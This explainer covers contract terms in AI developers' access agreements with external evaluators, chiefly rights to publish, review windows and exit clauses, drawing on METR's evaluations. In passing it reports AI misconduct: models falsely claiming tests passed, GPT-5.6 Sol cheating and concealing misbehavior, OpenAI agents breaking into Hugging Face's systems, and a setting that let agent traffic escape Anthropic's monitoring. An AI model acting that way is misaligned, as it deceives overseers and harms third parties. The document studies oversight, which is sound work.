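# Contract terms to protect independence in AI researcher access agreements

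## What an access agreement is and how it can shape findings

An access agreement is the contract, or set of standard terms, under which a company that builds an AI system (the developer) lets someone outside the company (the external evaluator) study that system. The evaluator may work at a university, a nonprofit or a testing firm. The agreement sets what the evaluator may see and for how long, and often what the evaluator may say afterwards. Regulators, customers and journalists who rely on the published results therefore have a stake in terms they did not negotiate and usually cannot read.

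Outsiders need permission to study most leading AI systems because the systems are closed. The developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) on its own servers. Everyone else sends questions through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model, and the developer can limit or cut off this access. Outsiders don't need permission when the weights are public. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI, lists 15 evaluation reports in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* and marks 12 of them as partnerships. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

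A public account also gives access only to the public product. Unreleased versions, training records and the systems a developer uses to monitor its own AI agents stay inside the company. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), when developers do give outsiders access to these, they typically use one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

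### Four forms of access

Ordinary terms of service are the lightest form of access agreement. A researcher opens an account like any other customer and tests the product the public uses. The developer does not choose the project or approve the draft. But the terms also bind researchers, and they may forbid what a safety test requires, such as coaxing a model into harmful answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. This risk has led to calls for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow stated rules in good faith.

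Researcher access programs add a selection step. The developer takes applications and gives approved applicants free credits for its models, or sometimes special models or data. Conditions can cover who is eligible, which countries are included, how long access lasts, what it may be used for, and the terms for publication and renewal.

Evaluators test models before release under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which requires them to keep what they learn confidential. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving evaluators access to early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organizations, the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text it generates before answering. Evaluators normally work from their own offices.

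In an embedded assessment, the evaluator gets access close to an employee's, usually inside the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first one to March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The staff member found that changing a single setting mislabeled an agent's traffic, making it much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so outside testing would probably have missed it. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI later committed to hosting more such assessments, and agreements followed in autumn 2026.

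Better access makes the developer's consent to publication matter more, because much of what an embedded evaluator sees is confidential. When a finding is about a public product, other people can test the product again.

Developers have good reasons for some of this control. An attacker who steals an evaluator's login might reach an unreleased model and, in the worst case, copy its weights. Someone who has watched engineers at work leaves knowing trade secrets, including some that were never written down. Internal records can contain personal data, and users have a claim to privacy no matter who reads it. Publishing details of how a model might help with biological or chemical weapons can cause harm, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers already withhold some of them for that reason. Charnock and colleagues treat embarrassment differently, holding that a developer that invites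 scrutiny must largely accept the chance that researchers will find something improper.

### One study, from application to publication

Suppose three university researchers suspect that coding models sometimes report that software passed its tests when it failed them. They want to measure how often an unreleased model does this, so they ask its developer for early access.

A developer can turn researchers down, or prefer a team whose past results were milder, and readers of the published research will not know. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the industry body's member companies, where developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. The stated criteria are practical, such as the risk at stake and the assessor's qualifications. Charnock and colleagues warn that case-by-case arrangements may also produce a selection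 effect, if developers commission reviews more readily when they expect good news. They give no figures for how often this happens.

A developer that grants access may still propose a narrower scope, asking researchers to check a test the company already uses instead of designing a new one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this confirmation and distinguishes it from assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods. Confirmation can expose a bad test, but it is a poor way to find behavior that nobody at the company thought to test. There can still be sound reasons for it. When OpenAI studied how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if misused, it asked outsiders to review its experiments because few of them had the equipment to run their own. It changed the experiments in response to their comments.

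What researchers can find also depends on what they can access. If they cannot read the model's reasoning, they can count false reports of success but will struggle to tell whether the model misread the test results or noted the failure and claimed success anyway. Having enough time matters as much. In November 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It received one version on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11 it learned that the later version was final, and on November 12 that a bug might have affected that version and that the tests should ideally be rerun. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. Late bugs are normal in software, and nothing in METR's account suggests bad faith, but METR depended on OpenAI for the right version and enough time to test it. It also relied on OpenAI's statements on matters it had not verified, including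 the statement that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

Payment is a less obvious influence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or credits, though some decline. It never makes payment contingent on results. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which developers meter model use). Such credits may matter more than a fee to the three academics, because a university that can pay salaries may not be able to pay for a million model runs.

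When the researchers finish, the agreement requires them to send the developer their draft. The developer has a set time to review it, called the review window, and can request redactions, which are removals of specific information. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy leaves more room for dispute. If the draft says the model lied, the developer may call that a factual error, while the researchers consider it their interpretation. Redactions can also be minor. Lucas Sato of METR listed those in its report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. By Sato's account, none of them affected the conclusions or the tone.

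The publication clause determines whether the paper can appear at all. A veto is a contractual power to stop a report or a finding, and an agreement can create one without using the word. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published let the evaluator use its work for research and academic publication only if it first submits the text and gets written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date, along with work created or discovered through that model. Under such a clause, the team's main result, the rate of false claims, is confidential before launch. Another excerpt exempts noncommercial academic results that come from a generally available version. A team with that clause could repeat the study after launch and publish it, but the result would come too late to inform the decision to release.

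Confidentiality can also limit what researchers say outside their papers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) quotes staff rules under which employees may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. Outside official communication, they should avoid saying, for example, that no lab has anything close to a given ability. These are METR's own precautions, and they mean the people who know most about unreleased models must be unusually careful in general debate.

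Researchers who want to repeat a study on a developer's next model need access again. Adan and colleagues draw on Whittaker's (2021) argument that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure come under pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even if nobody censors them. In 12 African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that control over a test's design without control over its resources never brought more than partial independence. This is weaker evidence of pressure than it may seem, because their definition of independence already includes being able to continue without risking one's access, and an analysis of project documents cannot easily show whether anyone softened a finding.

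The table matches the proposed protective terms to these points.

| Point of influence | Proposed term | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of researcher | Disclosure of ties and terms (partial protection) | Readers learn of connections between the evaluator and the developer |
| Scope | Preregistration: a timestamped record of questions, methods and planned analyses before anyone knows the results | Later changes become visible |
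| Access | Access rights agreed before work starts | The developer cannot quietly narrow access midway |
| Payment | Disclosure of sponsorship; no payment that depends on results | Readers can judge the incentive |
| Draft review | A short review window and a closed list of grounds for redaction | Review cannot become indefinite delay or rewriting |
| Publication | A right to publish, with editorial control for the evaluator | The developer has no veto |
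| Renewal | No revocation or refusal of access because of unfavorable results | A critical finding does not cost the evaluator its next study |

Editorial control here means the evaluator's right to decide the analysis, conclusions and wording of its own report. Contract terms offer the least protection in the selection of evaluators (the first row), because a developer chooses its evaluators before it has a contract with them, and no clause in that contract can help a team it rejected.

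### Rights, customs and assurances

How well any of these terms protects the evaluator's independence depends on whether it is a contractual right, a custom or an informal assurance. A contractual right is a promise in the agreement that the evaluator can enforce. A custom is what the developer has usually done, and an informal assurance is what its staff have told the evaluator they intend to do. As long as both sides are content, the evaluator can publish the same paper under any of the three.

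Suppose the developer asks the university team to delete its main result. If the researchers have a right to publish, they can refuse and publish it anyway. If they have only custom to rely on, they can object that the company has never made such a request before. If they have only an assurance, they can point to the email promising that the review would cover only trade secrets. The developer may well give way in either case, but if the signed agreement requires its written approval, it can also withhold that approval.

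When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would review the report for confidential material, not to approve its conclusions about safety. METR reported that the review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR disclosed this in the report and said the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. This is close to the best case for an informal arrangement, since OpenAI kept to the understanding and METR told readers about its limits.

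A good record of published reports does not establish how such an arrangement would hold up in a dispute, because the record would not include any report that the developer blocked. Readers may not even learn which kind of protection an evaluator had, because an agreement can make its own terms confidential, as one of the OpenAI excerpts does. Researchers who know that the developer can refuse approval may also leave a contentious sentence out of the first draft, so the developer never has to object to it.

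## The main proposals and who made them

Since 2024, researchers, evaluators and developers have set out their views on access terms in six main documents. None is a law or a contract, so no developer has to follow them. They cover different kinds of access, from ordinary accounts to embedded assessments, so they do not all address the same problem.

### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a paper with 23 authors, dealt with researchers who use the same products as the general public. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) An open letter to AI companies accompanied the paper. Eight researchers, including Shayne Longpre of MIT and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, summarized the proposal in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, which had earlier made a similar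 proposal for research on social media.

The group complained that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited the tests that reveal safety problems. Some companies already protected security researchers from legal action, but that protection generally covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorized access to an account, and left out research on problems such as biased or dangerous answers. The group asked companies to offer a voluntary safe harbor against lawsuits and account suspensions. In return, researchers would follow rules for reporting flaws, protect privacy and avoid disrupting the service.

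The group says that OpenAI saw an early draft of the proposal and, in response, extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" before the proposal was published. The proposal covers only models already on the market. It leaves out testing before release, along with the questions of draft review and vetoes that such testing raises.

### A standard and a letter from evaluators

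Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organizations that evaluate AI independently of its developers. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the network's AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, to December 4, 2025. The standard comes with a checklist for evaluators, which includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

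SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, describes how it meets AEF-1 under five headings, which cover sufficient access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparency about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. METR and Transluce have also used the standard in published evaluations.

AEF-1 commits evaluators but not developers, so an evaluator can easily adopt it without anyone else's consent. However, the standard can't give an evaluator a right that its contract withholds. If an access agreement requires written approval before publication, an evaluator that follows AEF-1 can decline the work, or accept it and tell readers about the restriction, but it can't remove the clause.

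Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, calls AEF-1 full of loopholes. He complains that it runs to about 19 pages, while medical journal editors use about one, and that its references are nearly all about AI and apparently ignore the long literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. He also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. This last objection matters most for contract terms because, while a better checklist could close some of the other gaps, only the developer can promise that the evaluator won't lose its next project over an unwelcome result.

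The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* is an open letter to developers dated September 18, 2026, written after the heads of several AI companies called for embedded assessments. Transluce counts more than 200 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They signed in a personal capacity, so the letter does not commit their employers.

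The signatories want every frontier developer (one working on the most capable models) to host evaluators, and set five minimum conditions. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Developers should host more than one evaluation organization and let them report where they disagree with each other or with company staff. Non-disclosure agreements should be narrow enough for evaluators to publish their findings and evidence with only limited redactions. Developers should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. The signatories say that the list is not comprehensive and that such conditions need to be standardized and enforced.

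### Proposals for audits and embedded assessments

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, is broader than the letter. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and that they examine the whole company, including its governance and internal use of AI. The paper has nearly 50 authors, but according to a note, those other than Miles Brundage do not necessarily endorse all of it.

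The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, by how much confidence readers can place in the conclusions. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more non-public information and rely less on company statements. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet audit at Level 3 or 4.

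Contract terms are a small part of this plan. The paper calls for standardized terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a favorable auditor, and for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. It goes further than the others on enforcement, recommending a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

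*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, is narrower and covers the agreement itself in the most detail. Charnock and colleagues want four matters settled before work begins: access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. Evaluators would then publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, and the evaluator would tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

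The paper also considers offering reluctant developers an exit clause, which would let them block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. Charnock and colleagues accept that this might persuade more companies to take part, but they recommend guarantees that a developer cannot block publication.

These 2026 documents agree partly because the same people worked on them. *Embedded Assessments* has eight authors, four of whom (Markus Anderljung, Stephen Casper, Anka Reuel and Jonas Freund) also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Anderljung and Casper also signed the forum's letter, which Charnock and colleagues cite for their minimum standard of independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve members in the forum and describes the same names recurring on members' boards, shared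 funders and former company staff. This overlap makes the documents' agreement weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it looks, though some overlap is hard to avoid in a field with few experts, and it does not make the recommendations wrong.

### The developers' position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Third-Party Assessments* on August 4, 2025. The Forum prescribed no standards in it and noted that none existed at the time. Its members use outside assessors "where appropriate" to complement their internal safety work.

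The Frontier Model Forum's position differs from the evaluators' proposals mainly in whether assessors must justify access or developers must justify refusing it. The Forum says assessors should get the minimum information necessary, sign confidentiality agreements and show that they can handle privileged access before they receive any. Charnock and colleagues say developers should grant access to relevant information by default and give specific reasons for any refusal. Both positions allow for trade secrets and security. But a developer that shares only the minimum also decides what the minimum is, and an evaluator may not know enough about the company's systems to dispute that decision.

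The two sides also mean different things by independence. The Frontier Model Forum values independent judgment and fresh methods, but accepts that a company's own staff can sometimes provide both if they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests. The AI Evaluator Forum letter rules out evaluation organizations that a frontier developer owns or governs, or that have other significant business with one.

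The 2025 industry report does not address vetoes, review periods or retaliation, though it lists sustainable funding for assessors and protocols for sharing findings among the matters that need more work. The omission does not mean companies reject such terms, and individual companies have since gone further. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report in 2026 and let it publish without their approval. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a later proposal for evaluators to test developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly, notes that some developers have also issued their own principles. The 2025 report is therefore best read as the industry's common starting point rather than a guide to what each company would sign today.

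### Where the proposals agree

The table compares the six documents on the five protective terms. "Required" means the document treats the term as a minimum condition, "recommended" means it advises the term, and "partial" means it covers some of the term. The AEF-1 row is based on SecureBio's examples and the clauses Bak-Coleman quotes, and the *Frontier AI Auditing* row is based on that paper's executive summary. In those two rows, "not listed" means the term does not appear in these sources, which is weaker evidence of omission than "absent".

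| Document | Right to publish | Short review on limited grounds | No loss of access for unfavorable results | Study plan fixed in advance | Disclosure of sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor proposal (2024) | Absent | Absent | Recommended, for good-faith research on released models | Absent | Absent |
| AEF-1 (December 2025) | Partial: evaluator controls the write-up | Partial: limited grounds, no period listed | Not listed | Not listed | Required |
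| *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) | Partial: expects summarized or redacted public reports | Partial: company may correct factual errors | Partial: standard terms to stop companies shopping for auditors | Not listed | Required |
| Open letter, AI Evaluator Forum (September 2026) | Required | Partial: limited grounds and a time limit, but no number of days | Partial: no retaliation, but no mention of lost access | Absent | Required |
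| *Embedded Assessments*, Charnock and colleagues (September 2026) | Recommended | Partial: limited grounds and a time limit, but no number of days | Partial: access rights agreed in advance, no promise of renewal | Absent | Recommended |
| *Third-Party Assessments*, Frontier Model Forum (August 2025) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Disclosure has the widest support. All four documents from evaluators and their allies since December 2025 call for it, usually as part of a broader duty to disclose conflicts of interest. It is the easiest term for a developer to accept, since the evaluator does most of the work.

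The two documents from September 2026, both about embedded assessments, give the strongest support for a right to publish. This right is separate from control over a report's wording, since an evaluator can have full control and still lack permission to release the report. AEF-1 seems to offer less support for publishing. SecureBio lists control over the analysis and write-up among its AEF-1 commitments, but puts publishing its own independent reports under "additional practices".

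None of the proposals specifies how long a review period should last. The open letter calls for a "time-limited" redaction process, and Charnock and colleagues describe a "time-limited opportunity" for the developer to point out errors and request redactions. Either description would allow a review of one week or six months. The quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues want would put some pressure on the developer, because a three-month review would run into the next report, but this indirect limit would not help a team doing a single study.

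Protection against losing access is patchy too. The 2024 proposal deals with it most directly, but only for accounts on public products. The letter's condition on retaliation mentions lawsuits and funding, but leaves open whether not inviting an evaluator back counts as retaliation. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access rights in advance, which protects an evaluator during an assessment. The continuous assessments they prefer might help afterwards, since a developer has fewer chances to quietly let an arrangement lapse if it has no end date.

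None of the six rows includes preregistration. One likely reason is that the drafters were worried about the opposite problem, a developer that holds evaluators to a narrow plan. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge, and Charnock and colleagues want a procedure for requesting more access when something unexpected turns up. The closest thing to a fixed plan is an option in *Embedded Assessments* for reviews with no set end date, which would continue until the evaluator had met criteria agreed at the outset, such as completing specified tests. Readers could not tell from those criteria whether the evaluator or the developer had changed the question after seeing the results.

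### No ready-to-sign template

None of these documents is a contract that a developer and an evaluator could fill in and sign. AEF-1 comes closest, but the evaluator completes its checklist, which doesn't commit the developer to anything. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual templates so that the two sides don't have to draft each agreement from scratch, and list them as further work. This suggests that they knew of no suitable template in September 2026, although a developer or law firm may well have an unpublished one.

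To turn the proposals into a template, drafters would have to settle questions that the proposals leave open. They would have to define "time-limited" as a number of days, decide what happens if the developer misses the deadline, and decide whether a ban on retaliation covers a refusal to renew. The standardized terms of engagement that Brundage and colleagues call for would require the same decisions.

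The lack of a template probably hurts small teams most. A large evaluation organization can pay lawyers to negotiate, and developers that want its endorsement have a reason to compromise. Three academics asking for early access to a model have much less bargaining power, and may have to accept the developer's wording or give up the study.

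## The right to publish

A right to publish lets an evaluator release its findings against the developer's wishes. The right matters most when the findings would embarrass the developer, since developers have little reason to hold back flattering ones. One way to compare publication clauses is therefore to ask what the public would learn under each in that case.

### Five arrangements

Suppose the three university researchers find that, in one run out of five, an unreleased coding model falsely reports that software passed its tests, and the developer dislikes the number. The table shows what happens to that result under five arrangements, from the weakest to the strongest.

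| Arrangement | What the developer controls | What the public learns about the bad result |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Everything, including whether anyone knows of the study | Nothing |
| A statement that a review took place | The findings | Who did the study, why and when, but not what they found |
| Publication with the developer's approval | Any part of the text, or all of it | Anything from the full result to nothing |
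| Publication with an exit clause | Whether the report appears, but not its wording | The full result, or only a notice that a review took place |
| Editorial control with no veto | Limited redactions of confidential material | The result, perhaps without some of the evidence |

Charnock and colleagues assume that evaluators will give the developer their full findings, whatever is made public. Even under the weakest arrangement, then, the developer could correct a problem in the model before launch, but it would face no public pressure to do so because nobody outside would know about the problem.

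A bare statement that testing took place gives the public slightly more information, but it can also mislead. If the developer announces that university researchers tested the model before release, many readers will assume that the model did well, although the announcement would be just as true if it had done badly. Charnock and colleagues warn that such statements could create a false sense of security.

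Publication with approval has the widest range of outcomes. The developer might approve the whole paper, or it might refuse the figure but accept a sentence saying that the model "sometimes" misreports test results, which is accurate but much less informative. If it refuses everything, the public learns no more than under the weakest arrangement. A team that has to accept an approval clause can limit the damage by negotiating in advance the right to disclose at least that the study took place.

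An exit clause stops the developer from editing the evaluator's report. The developer must either accept the report as written or withhold all of it, in which case the public would still get the basic notice that Charnock and colleagues describe. A silent exit does not guarantee that notice. The developer can withdraw without the public finding out, so a bad result can stay hidden.

Only editorial control without a veto ensures that the finding is published, and even then much depends on how the agreement defines confidential information. The definition in OpenAI's contract excerpt is broad enough to cover an unreleased model's outputs. Under a definition that broad, a power to redact confidential information amounts to a veto over publishing the one-in-five figure.

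Charnock and colleagues distinguish a summary from a detailed report, which sets out the evidence and reasoning behind each conclusion. They expect disputes over what belongs in a summary, such as whether to include a near miss that harmed nobody but exposed an important weakness. A detailed report avoids some of these disputes, but a promise of one gives little protection if the developer can cancel it. After looking at METR's recent reports, Charnock and colleagues conclude that the priority is clearer commitments on disclosure, not simply longer reports.

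### METR's publication terms, 2023 to August 2026

METR has evaluated models from several developers and often discloses some details of its access terms. Its record is probably the best public evidence of how these arrangements work in practice.

METR began with almost no right to publish. When it was called ARC Evals and was part of another nonprofit, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under NDAs. METR objected to people calling these pilots audits. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* later explained that METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Even so, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a public report on the two models from March 2023.

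By August 7, 2025, when METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, it was releasing long reports with a note about its independence. Under the terms, which METR later also had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, but there was an informal understanding that its review would be narrower. OpenAI seems to have kept to this understanding, since the redactions Sato listed were minor. Sato argued that such a review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

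Even if a developer can block conclusions based on non-public information, an evaluator can still test the public version of a model once it is on sale and publish the scores. The evaluator's judgment about risk is easier to block. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on the model's reasoning and on OpenAI's statements about its training. Without these, METR could still have reported how well the model did on software tasks, but it would have had much less basis for saying whether the model might be hiding its abilities.

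The March 2026 pilot at Anthropic produced more findings, but the public saw very few of them at first. David Rein of METR carried out the three-week exercise and wrote a 26-page report. METR gave it to Anthropic, and only some of METR's own staff received even a redacted version. In a short post on March 26, METR announced the exercise and reported that Rein had found several new vulnerabilities, that Anthropic had fixed some of them, and that none severely undermined the main claims in an earlier Anthropic risk report.

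METR added fuller findings in May, including long quotations from Rein, who called one weakness "a pretty severe vulnerability". This is compatible with the March post, because a system can have a severe flaw even if the company's main claims are right. But readers in March had only the milder statement. METR did not explain in the post whether Anthropic had insisted on the short version or METR had chosen it, perhaps to give Anthropic time to make repairs. The two-month gap is easy to defend if security was the reason.

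### The Frontier Risk Report and its exit option

METR published the May findings in its Frontier Risk Report on May 19, 2026, under much better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information with METR and gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR did not need their approval to publish and told readers that the companies "had no editorial control".

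An unfavorable finding would therefore have reached the public under these terms, though perhaps without the facts behind it. Charnock and colleagues point out that the published version omits some supporting context without marking each omission. Readers may struggle to tell whether a judgment is weakly supported or its support is confidential.

Companies could reportedly also withdraw from the exercise without this being disclosed. METR's progress report names the four participants but doesn't give the exit terms or the number of companies that METR approached or that dropped out. How much such an option could hide depends on its deadline. A company that can leave only before it hands over any evidence has no findings to hide, while one that can leave after reading its private report could do so to keep specific findings from being published. A late exit would also greatly weaken the rule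 that companies could not block the report, because a company could achieve nearly the same thing by removing itself from it.

A company's silent exit is especially damaging to a report that covers several companies. METR stated its main conclusions about AI companies in general and did not grade each one. If the company with the worst results leaves such a group, the conclusions may be accurate for the remaining companies, but readers who apply them to the whole industry will be too optimistic.

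### A return to approval

Better terms for one project did not carry over to the next. On June 26, 2026, five weeks after the Frontier Risk Report, METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had required its communications and legal team to review and approve the post. As with GPT-5, OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions, softened by the same informal understanding. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public.

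OpenAI did approve some unflattering material, which is evidence that it does not use its approval right to remove everything embarrassing. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and that the model sometimes concealed misbehavior. However, METR also concluded that the model did not reach the critical level of risk in OpenAI's safety policy, and it credited OpenAI with detecting and reporting the bad behavior. The approval right has not been publicly tested on a finding that would have given OpenAI a strong reason to delay a release.

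A few weeks later OpenAI invited outsiders to study a serious incident. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26.

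OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators were therefore guaranteed little more than the right to say that a review took place. They improved on this by trying to agree with OpenAI on a description of each redaction, and by opening the report with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything else important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had cut the main findings, readers would probably have learned that something important was missing, but not what it was.

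The investigators published a long, detailed account. OpenAI extended the planned two days of work to six, partly to fill gaps that METR had pointed out, and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The report is unflattering, since METR estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack. But OpenAI had already discussed the incident in public, and Hugging Face also knew about it. A developer gains little by suppressing a report on an incident that is already public, so this case does not show how OpenAI would treat a bad finding that nobody else knew about.

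Beyond redactions, OpenAI's feedback also led the investigators to make corrections and change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these edits may have improved the report. By contrast, METR said OpenAI's review had not changed the conclusions or tone of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

In a footnote to the August report, METR said that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive claims and conclusions. Few evaluators are this candid. A stronger right to publish would not have removed these concerns.

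Anthropic held a veto in some of its agreements too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have stopped their review or redacted any part of it. They reported no redactions and no changes to their conclusions. METR had taken on the review before Anthropic announced new terms for evaluators in October 2026, the same month the review came out. Similar agreements at OpenAI followed in November.

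Between 2023 and August 2026, METR got its best terms in the project with four companies. The single-company projects before and after it left the developer with more control. This may be because a company finds it harder to demand a veto when its rivals have agreed to do without one. METR may also have had more bargaining power in the four-company project because it could have gone ahead with three, whereas an investigation of an OpenAI incident can't go ahead without OpenAI.

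### Do exit clauses help?

The argument for an exit clause is that more developers will take part. A developer has to decide whether to host evaluators before it knows what they will find, and the clause limits how badly that decision can turn out. Even a developer that withdraws will have received the private findings, which can be valuable. Within a day, Anthropic fixed one of the flaws that Rein found, long before METR published any details. METR worries about discouraging future invitations, which suggests that evaluators are also concerned about participation.

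The objection to letting developers withdraw is that bad results go unpublished, and the remaining results make developers look better than they are. Suppose evaluators assess ten developers and find serious problems at three, and two of those three withdraw. The published results would then show serious problems at one of eight developers instead of three of ten.

| Rule | Reports published | Reports of serious problems | What readers know about the other developers |
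|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 10 | 3 | There are no others |
| Exit with public notice | 8 | 1 | Two named developers withheld their findings |
| Silent exit | 8 | 1 | Nothing |

With no exit, readers learn that 30% of the developers have serious problems. With a silent exit, they see serious problems in one of eight reports, or 12.5%, and have no reason to correct the figure. That is less than half the true rate, even if every published report is accurate and complete.

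Public notice of withdrawals lets readers work out how misleading the published results could be. Between one and three of the ten developers have serious problems, depending on what the two missing reports found. Readers will tend to suspect that both were bad, because a developer with good results has good reason to publish them. This suspicion also gives developers with mediocre results a reason to stay, since readers would otherwise group them with the worst. The pressure is weaker if developers sometimes withdraw for legitimate reasons, such as a legal dispute or a security concern, because a developer hiding poor results can then give the same reasons.

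The example so far assumes that all ten developers would take part under any rule, which a supporter of exit clauses would dispute. Suppose instead that the same two developers would refuse to take part without an exit clause. The public would again see eight reports, one of them bad, and the two developers would never get the private findings that might help them fix their problems. Allowing even a silent exit would then take nothing from the public, whereas it would hide two of the three most important findings if the two developers would have taken part anyway.

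The disagreement is therefore about how many developers would refuse to take part without an exit. Charnock and colleagues give no figures when they discuss the clause, and METR's record does not settle the question. The Frontier Risk Report showed that four large companies would take part without a veto over the conclusions. But if those companies could also leave silently, their participation is no evidence that they would have joined without that option. Evaluators also cannot easily reserve the clause for developers that need it, because developers that would have signed without it still have good reason to ask for it.

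A developer that has never hosted evaluators has a stronger case for being allowed to exit than Anthropic or OpenAI, whose chief executives have publicly committed to embedded assessments and would find it awkward to refuse now. But even a newcomer has a weak case for exiting without public notice. It might argue that the notice requirement would deter it from hosting evaluators, because withdrawing looks bad. Withdrawing looks bad because readers can learn something from it, and a silent exit would keep that information from them.

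Silence might work less well for the largest developers, since there are so few of them that readers may notice when one is missing, though they still could not tell why. The AI company xAI has given METR access and free tokens, but it is not among the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report. Nothing suggests that xAI withdrew, and METR may never have invited it, but the report would look the same to readers if xAI had withdrawn silently.

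If an evaluator does let a developer withdraw, it should set a deadline as well as require public notice. The agreement could let the developer leave freely until the evaluator delivers its first findings. The developer then couldn't withdraw in response to those findings, although it might still leave early if it already knew about a weakness. This deadline is harder to set in an embedded assessment, where evaluators talk to staff every day and the developer hears about problems as they come up. During the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR gave OpenAI two private reports before its third visit. For long embedded assessments, it might be more workable to let the developer end the evaluator's future access but not withhold what the evaluator has already found.

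## Time limits on review and limits on redaction

An evaluator with a secure right to publish usually still has to show the developer a draft. The developer may find real problems in it, such as a screenshot that reveals a password. But it can also delay an unwelcome report until the findings are out of date, or remove the facts that make them convincing. An agreement therefore needs both a deadline for review and a closed list of permitted objections. A three-day deadline doesn't stop a developer from striking out the main result if it can object to anything. If there is no deadline, the developer can spend a year deciding whether anything in the draft falls under even a narrow list.

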